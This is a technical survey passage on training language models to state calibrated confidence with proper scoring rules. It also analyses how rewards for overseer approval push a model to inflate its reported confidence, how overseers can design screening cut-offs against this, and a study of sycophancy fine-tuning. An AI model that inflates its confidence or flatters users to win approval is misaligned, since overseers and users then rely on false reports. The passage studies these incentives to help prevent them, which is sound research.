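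Noise alone doesn't explain a lasting loss of calibration. The average Brier penalty against the actual result differs from the penalty against the true rate only by a constant, so the same report minimizes both. If the training used standard GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation would explain it. Scoring against the empirical win rate would remove that bias as well as the noise, because the reward for a report would no longer depend on chance, and dividing a fixed reward by a positive number doesn't change which report is best. Training on the actual results without the division would separate the two explanations.

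In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) show that single outcomes can be enough to train calibration. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and report much better calibration, with accuracy that matched or exceeded that of models such as OpenAI's o1.

The win rate also has a drawback. It is the same for all games in the same recorded state, so training on it does not reward a model for using other information. The trained model's Brier score equalled that of a table-based estimator with the same inputs. The betting market scored slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game.

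### Training every confidence token at once

A developer can avoid sampling altogether at the position where the model writes its confidence, because the model computes a probability for every possible number there. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use those probabilities directly. After the model has written its answer and the word "Confidence", they take its probabilities for the tokens 0 to 100 and rescale them to add up to 1. The loss, which they call the tokenised Brier score, is

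Σ π(c)(c − y)².

This is the average Brier penalty over all the reports the model might write. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to q. This holds because the loss is linear in the probabilities, so spreading them over more tokens cannot lower it further.

They trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others.

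| Model | Error on HotpotQA, before → after | Average error on all five, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.11 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.44 → 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.29 |

ConfTuner had the lowest average error of the compared methods for every model, but not on every dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B on StrategyQA, averaging the confidence from three prompts gave an error of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for ConfTuner.

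The tokenised score removes sampling noise but not the factor π(c). Its gradient equals the average gradient of sampled training, so a report with almost zero probability still has an almost zero slope. This may explain why Qwen2.5-7B improved so little. Its initial error wasn't the largest, so the size of that error isn't a sufficient explanation. If it started with far lower probabilities for low numbers than the other two models, the slopes would be too small to move the report in a short training run. Comparing the three models' initial token probabilities would test this.

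The tokenised loss contains no anchor. Adding the policy KL for the confidence token would give the same optimum π* as sampled training. To anchor the value instead, a designer can report the mean of the token distribution rather than a sampled number. This mean is a computed number, so the formulas for quadratic and Bernoulli KL anchors apply to it.

### Subtracting the model's own probability

Typed decision models, such as the one that Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, describe, return a probability for each of several listed options without writing text. A simple reward for a sampled choice can train these probabilities, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that the model samples option k and receives

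y_k − p_k,

where y_k is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the probability that the model gave to it. Training treats the reward as a fixed number. The average policy gradient is

Σ p_k(y_k − p_k)∇ln p_k = Σ (y_k − p_k)∇p_k,

because p_k∇ln p_k equals ∇p_k. The Brier score over all options, Σ(p_k − y_k)², has the gradient 2Σ(p_k − y_k)∇p_k. The reward therefore follows exactly half the gradient that lowers the Brier score.

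If the reward were correctness alone, the model would learn to put all its probability on the option most likely to be right. Subtracting p_k lowers the reward for choosing an option as the model gives it more probability. For an option that is right 70% of the time, the average reward reaches zero at p_k = 0.7.

The identity doesn't hold for a confidence written as text. If a model earned y − c for an answer with a written report c, its average reward would be q − c, and the best report would always be 0. The subtraction works only when the subtracted number is the model's probability of choosing the option.

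*this-that-model-1.0* (2026) estimates the Brier reward without reading the probabilities. The method draws several options from the model, adds points for each draw that matches the outcome, and subtracts points for each pair of draws that match each other. On average, the result is 2p_k − Σp², where k is the correct option and the sum covers all options, which equals the negative Brier score plus a constant.

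Sampling is useful when a model learns from the results of its actions. If the right option is already known, a developer can train on a proper score directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) notes that this reaches the same optimum as a policy gradient on a reward for calibrated decisions, without the variance. Gan and colleagues also train their model directly, on the sum of the Brier score and the logarithmic penalty.

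### Can stated confidence track correctness?

A proper score can train written confidence only if the model can write higher numbers for right answers than for wrong ones. Kumaran found that written confidence predicts a model's later commitment better than it predicts correctness, which gives some reason to doubt that models can do this. He also compared written confidence with the probability the model gave its chosen option on multiple-choice questions, after a standard adjustment for overconfidence.

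The table covers eight combinations of model and dataset. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how much better each measure predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer than it predicted whether the answer was right.

| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Median advantage for the later choice |
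|---|---|---|
| Written, labelled scale | 0.53–0.65 | 0.13 |
| Written, 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | 0.20 |
| Option probability | 0.62–0.80 | 0.02 |

When Kumaran predicted correctness from all three measures together, the option probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the measures could explain. The written measures typically added about 2%. The option probability therefore contained better information about the answer than the model's written number did.

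He also examined the internal states of two open models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Each model's state just after answering predicted whether it would later stand by the answer, before any prompt had offered that choice. In Gemma 4, shifting the internal state along a direction linked to written confidence changed the later choice.

The models in his study had no additional calibration training, so the results show how they behave before such training and leave open what a proper score can achieve. The results also suggest that these models' reported confidences would be a poor reference for an anchor, since on one dataset Gemma 4 wrote 100 on more than 98% of questions.

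*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains written confidence on maths problems. The model writes a confidence c for its answer and a separate confidence d for its reasoning. The reward is RLCR's minus a penalty, which is λ(c − d)² for a right answer and λd² for a wrong one. λ can differ between the two cases. The table compares this method with RLCR. "Other" covers questions outside mathematics, such as trivia and science.

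| Model and questions | Accuracy, RLCR → RL-ARC | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 54.8% → 56.5% | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other | 46.0% → 47.3% | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.0% → 66.1% | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.76 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, other | 51.0% → 51.6% | 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| Distilled Llama-8B, maths | 52.1% → 56.7% | 0.29 → 0.25 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
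| Distilled Llama-8B, other | 42.1% → 43.3% | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.64 → 0.64 |

The calibration error fell in every row, but the AUROC rose clearly only for Qwen3-8B. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) explain in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that lowering every report without changing the order leaves AUROC the same but can change calibration error, which depends on the level of the reports.

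The form of the reward makes such a downward shift likely. Averaging it over outcomes and setting both slopes to zero gives d = qc and

c = q/(1 + λq(1 − q)).

The calculation here, which uses the same λ in both cases, shows that the reward isn't proper, because the best report is below q. At λ = 1, the best report for a question with q = 0.5 is 0.4. The extra term acts like an anchor, pulling the report towards a second, lower one. This bias would help models that are still overconfident after RLCR, as they usually are on unfamiliar questions. A smaller calibration error is therefore weak evidence that the reports follow correctness more closely.

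The AUROC figures are better evidence, and some of those on maths are encouraging. The AUROC of Qwen3-8B's written confidence rose from 0.51 to 0.76 with RLCR and to 0.83 with RL-ARC, the latter as high as a separate model trained to predict whether its answers were right. So at least some models can learn to write confidences that track correctness on familiar kinds of question. On other kinds, the RL-ARC models scored between 0.54 and 0.69, close to the range Kumaran found for written confidence without calibration training, though on different models and datasets.

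## When a high report also wins approval

An anchor pulls a report towards an earlier model's report, whereas a reward for approval pulls it towards whatever figure is most likely to be approved. Suppose a coding model must state how likely its change is to work, and a person uses that figure to decide whether the model may go ahead. If the model is rewarded for going ahead, it has a reason to overstate its confidence, even if it is also trained with a proper scoring rule.

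### What a bonus does to a scored report

Let a report c earn a bonus a(c) on top of a Brier penalty of weight k. The part of the expected reward that depends on c is

−k(c − q)² + a(c).

If the bonus is smooth and the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero, so

c = q + a′(c)/(2k).

With k = 1, a bonus of 0.2c has a slope of 0.2 everywhere, so it adds 0.1 to every report, up to the limit of 1. The report is 0.4 when q = 0.3, and it is 1 whenever q is above 0.9. Below that limit, the exaggeration worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01 and increases the bonus by 0.02.

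Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, derive the same condition for other scores, with the factor Γ″(c) in place of the 2. Under the logarithmic score, the inflation is a′(c)·c(1 − c)/k, which shrinks as c approaches 0 or 1. The bonus of 0.2c then raises a report from 0.5 to 0.550, but only from 0.95 to 0.958.

A bonus with a positive slope at the honest report q pushes the report above q. An anchor is a negative bonus whose slope is zero at the reference c0, so it doesn't shift the report when c0 is calibrated.

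With k = 1, a quadratic anchor and a bonus of constant slope s together give

c = (2q + βc0 + s)/(2 + β).

If the reference was honest (c0 = q), the anchor reduces the inflation from s/2 to s/(2 + β). For the bonus of 0.2c at β = 1, the inflation falls from 0.1 to 0.067. In the running example (q = 0.3, c0 = 0.9), the anchor and the bonus both raise the report, which ends up at 0.567 instead of the 0.5 that the anchor alone would give.

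### Paying for accuracy and for approval

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma let the bonus come from an overseer's decision. An agent, which could be a person, a company or a model, wants to take an action that will succeed with probability q. The agent knows q and the overseer doesn't. The agent reports c, and the overseer approves the action with probability g(c), a rule fixed in advance. If approval is worth γ to the agent, the bonus is γg(c), and the agent maximises

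γg(c) − k × (cost of reporting c when the truth is q).

The cost is (c − q)² under the Brier score and KL(q‖c) under the logarithmic score.

The overseer receives u_s if an approved action succeeds, u_f if it fails and u_d for refusing. Approval is worthwhile when q is at least

t = (u_d − u_f)/(u_s − u_f).

With payoffs of 1, −λ and 0, t is the answering threshold λ/(1 + λ). Screening is perfect if the overseer approves every case with q above t and none below it.

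This model scores the agent the same way whether or not the overseer approves, so someone must find out whether each refused action would have worked, which may be hard in practice. If the Brier penalty applied only to approved actions and approval were worth 0.04, an honest agent with q = 0.95 would rather be refused, because its expected penalty if approved would be 0.0475.

### Why a straight-line rule can't screen

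Lovén and Tarkoma open by stating that an approval rule that isn't affine defeats truthful reporting. An affine rule, which is a constant plus a multiple of the report, can change the report too. The bonus of 0.2c, for example, adds 0.1 to it. Only a constant rule leaves honest reporting optimal for every q. Under the Brier score, however, an affine rule shifts every report by the same amount, so anyone who knows the rule can subtract the shift, except from reports at the limits of the scale.

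Their theorem concerns screening. Whenever perfect screening is attainable, the overseer's best rule is never affine. The proof needs only a few steps:

- Suppose the overseer approves no case with q below t. An agent in such a case gains nothing from approval, so its payoff is at most zero.
- No report can then offer that agent a profit. For every q below t and every report c, γg(c) is at most k times the cost of reporting c.
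- Take a report c below t and let q approach it. The cost shrinks to zero, so g(c) must be zero.

The rule therefore approves nobody who reports below t. An affine function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, so an affine rule meeting this condition would approve nobody.

The loss can be large. Suppose q is uniform on [0, 1], t = 0.7, and each approval is worth q − 0.7 to the overseer. Approving only the cases with q above 0.7 would gain the overseer an average of 0.045 per case. With γ = 0.04 and k = 1, approving with probability c loses an average of 0.021 per case, because the losses from the many cases below 0.7 outweigh the gains from the fewer cases above it, and the best affine rule here is to refuse everything.

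### The reserve report

Letting q approach t in the same inequality shows that, for any report c above t, γg(c) can't exceed k times the penalty for reporting c when the truth is t. A report can therefore receive full approval only if that penalty is at least γ/k. Lovén and Tarkoma call the report at which the penalty reaches γ/k the reserve, and they prove that approving every report at or above it screens perfectly.

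If t = 0.7, γ = 0.04 and k = 1, the reserve r under the Brier score solves (r − 0.7)² = 0.04, so r = 0.9. When q = 0.7, inflating the report to 0.9 adds an expected penalty of 0.04, which equals the benefit γ of approval.

| True probability q | Cost of reporting 0.9 | Best report | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.3 | no |
| 0.65 | 0.0625 | 0.65 | no |
| 0.71 | 0.0361 | 0.9 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.9 | yes |
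| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | yes |

Under the logarithmic score, the reserve solves KL(0.7‖r) = 0.04, which gives about 0.817. Each cut-off works only with its own score. An overseer who used 0.9 with the logarithmic score would refuse every case below about 0.806, and one who used 0.817 with the Brier score would approve cases down to 0.617.

The decisions are right although the reports aren't calibrated. If q is spread evenly, the actions reported at 0.9 have true probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9 and succeed 80% of the time. Correcting 0.9 to 0.8 would restore calibration for the group but couldn't recover the individual values of q. An overseer who uses the report only for approval doesn't need those values, but a doctor who reads it as a triage score or an insurer who uses it to set a premium does.

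The reserve doesn't depend on how common strong and weak cases are, but the overseer has to know γ/k to set it. If γ/k were actually 0.09, a cut-off of 0.9 would let through every case with q above 0.6. With q spread evenly, that error would reduce the value of screening by 0.005 per case, or 11% of the value of perfect screening.

Under the Brier score with t = 0.7, no cut-off screens perfectly if approval is worth more than 0.09, because that is the largest expected penalty for inflating a report to 1 when the agent should pass. At γ = 0.16, the overseer could instead approve reports of 1 with probability 0.09/0.16, or 56%. This reduces the expected gain from approval to 0.09 and screens out every case with q below 0.7, but it also rejects 44% of the good ones. The unclipped logarithmic score avoids the problem because a report of 1 has an infinite expected penalty whenever q is below 1.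 If a designer clips reports at 0.99, the expected penalty at q = 0.7 is at most 0.778.

### Cut-offs and gradient training

Lovén and Tarkoma assume that the agent compares all possible reports and picks the best. A model that computes its report and learns from the slope of its reward may not do this. With a cut-off at 0.9, the reward from approval has zero slope everywhere except at 0.9, so an honest report of 0.8 would stay at 0.8. The reserve therefore works only if reports inflate. Otherwise, the overseer would refuse good cases between 0.7 and 0.9 and lose 0.02 of the available 0.045 per case.

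The paper also proves that a gradual rule can screen perfectly. In the example, it gives an approval probability of

g(c) = (c − 0.7)²/0.04

between 0.7 and 0.9, with none below and certain approval above. At c = 0.8 the probability is 25%. Lovén and Tarkoma propose such a rule because real approval processes can't always jump from refusal to approval at one figure. The rule has another advantage for gradient training. Between 0.7 and 0.9, the slope of the bonus minus the slope of the Brier penalty is

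2(c − 0.7) − 2(c − q) = 2(q − 0.7).

So every report in that range rises if q is above 0.7 and falls if q is below 0.7. If training could set each report separately, it would reach the right decision from any starting report.

A straight ramp from 0.8 to 0.9 would also screen perfectly if the agent searched all reports. Its slope is 10, the smallest maximum slope any such rule can have. But its slope is zero between 0.7 and 0.8, so it would not move an honest report of 0.75.

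Lovén and colleagues find a similar difference between sharp and smooth rules. Under a sharp cut-off, an honest report is a local optimum, and a gradual search can get stuck there. Under a smooth rule with a positive slope at q, every local optimum lies above q. They also show that even a sharp cut-off pushes reports upward when a model samples them symmetrically around q, for example from a bell curve, because some samples cross the cut-off.

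### The behavioural credibility trilemma

Lovén and colleagues add the choice of action to this model and consider three properties:

- **Helpfulness:** the model always chooses the action with the highest task reward.
- **Calibration:** the report equals q for every action, not just on average.
- **Autonomy:** the overseer approves every action.

If the overseer doesn't know q, and on some tasks the most rewarding action has a q below the cut-off, then no model that knows q can always choose the most rewarding action, report honestly and win approval. On such a task, an honest report for that action falls below the cut-off, so the overseer refuses.

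Under a sharp cut-off, a model can have any two of helpfulness, honesty and autonomy. A helpful and honest model accepts being refused approval on the hard tasks, and a helpful and autonomous one inflates its reports. An honest and autonomous model switches to a safer, less useful action, provided that one exists for every hard task.

The impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions and needs no assumption about incentives, but it depends on the strict meaning of calibration. Suppose that q is 0.95 for half the tasks and 0.65 for the other half, and the cut-off is 0.75. A model that always reports 0.8 is calibrated across the whole group, gets approval every time and can still choose the best actions. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge this exception but reply that such a report gives the overseer no information about the particular task.

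The incentives determine which property gives way. If approval is worth γ times the task reward R, inflating a report to the cut-off r pays when

γR > k(r − q)².

With γ = 0.04 and r = 0.9, a model inflates its report when q is above 0.7 on a task with R = 1, but only when q is above 0.8 on a task with R = 0.25. A single cut-off may therefore be unable to screen both kinds of task. The calculation holds the action fixed, although a model might do better by switching to a safer action than by inflating its report.

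Checking reports against outcomes takes a lot of data. By one bound, about 600 graded cases are enough to detect reports inflated by 0.1 with error rates of 5%, and about 150 are enough if they are inflated by 0.2.

Lovén and colleagues propose two ways to keep reports honest. One is to enforce honest reporting and pass hard tasks to a competent person or system. The other is to have the report made by a separate critic that gets no reward for approval. The critic must have as much information about q as the model that acts. The probe that Che and colleagues trained on a model's internal state comes close to this design, since the probe itself was trained only on the Brier score.

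### An experiment with selected answers

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions by selecting among answers, without training a model. They sampled up to 32 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks. The report was the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. They then kept the answer with the highest value of

−k(c − y)² + γ·(1 if c is at or above the cut-off, otherwise 0).

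With no approval bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers reduced the average Brier penalty from about 0.55 to 0.27. With a bonus weighted four times as heavily as the Brier penalty, the average penalty was 0.39. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below a cut-off of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected reports fell between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% of single samples and 19.2% of reports from randomly selected answers.

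The inflation stopped growing once γ/k reached about 1. In the selection formula, the Brier penalty never exceeds k, so with a bonus larger than k, any report above the cut-off beats any report below it. Among wrong answers above the cut-off, the one with the lowest report then scores best, which explains the cluster just above 0.7.

The results therefore confirm the arithmetic of the reward more than they show how models behave. The selector had information about which answers were right, and its formula explicitly rewarded high reports. The same pattern appeared with two other models, Gemma 2 and Yi, but none of the models learned to inflate its reports. Lovén and colleagues had first tried confidence stated in words and dropped it because the reports were degenerate.

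### Calibration after sycophancy training

A model can also win approval by agreeing with its user. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to do this on trivia questions. Each prompt suggested a wrong answer. The reward was 1 for agreeing with that answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for anything else, with up to 0.5 more for words such as "certainly" and "definitely". Training ran for 750 steps of GRPO with a KL anchor of weight 0.1.

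There was no proper score to counter these rewards, so only the anchor and the model's existing habits limited how much it inflated its reports. Without a score, a computed report with a quadratic anchor and a bonus of slope s balances at c = c0 + s/β. The anchor limits the inflation, but nothing pulls the report towards q.

Sahoo then tested the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no suggested answers. Confidence was the probability the model gave to its preferred option.

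| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 0.097 |
| After ordinary training on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 |
| After sycophancy training | 54.9% | 0.103 |

The differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.38 against the starting model and 0.41 against ordinary training), so the experiment doesn't show the collapse named in the paper's title. Adjusting the probabilities on 200 held-out questions reduced the error to 0.042 for the sycophancy-trained model and 0.060 for the starting model, so there is also no sign of lasting damage from the sycophancy training.

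The training may have been too weak. In two of three sample prompts, the starting model corrected the false suggestion, so it may rarely have produced the agreement that would earn a reward. The test measured option probabilities, while the reward acted on the model's wording, so the test could have missed a change in how confidently the model writes. Sahoo estimates that detecting a difference of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions or much stronger training.

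Sahoo suggests adding the penalty −|c − y| to the reward as a possible safeguard. This absolute-error score isn't proper because the best report jumps from 0 to 1 as q passes 0.5. A bonus of 0.2c lowers the switching point to q = 0.4, so a model that is usually wrong could do best by reporting certainty. Squaring the difference would turn the penalty into the Brier score, and the same bonus would then raise the best report by at most 0.1.
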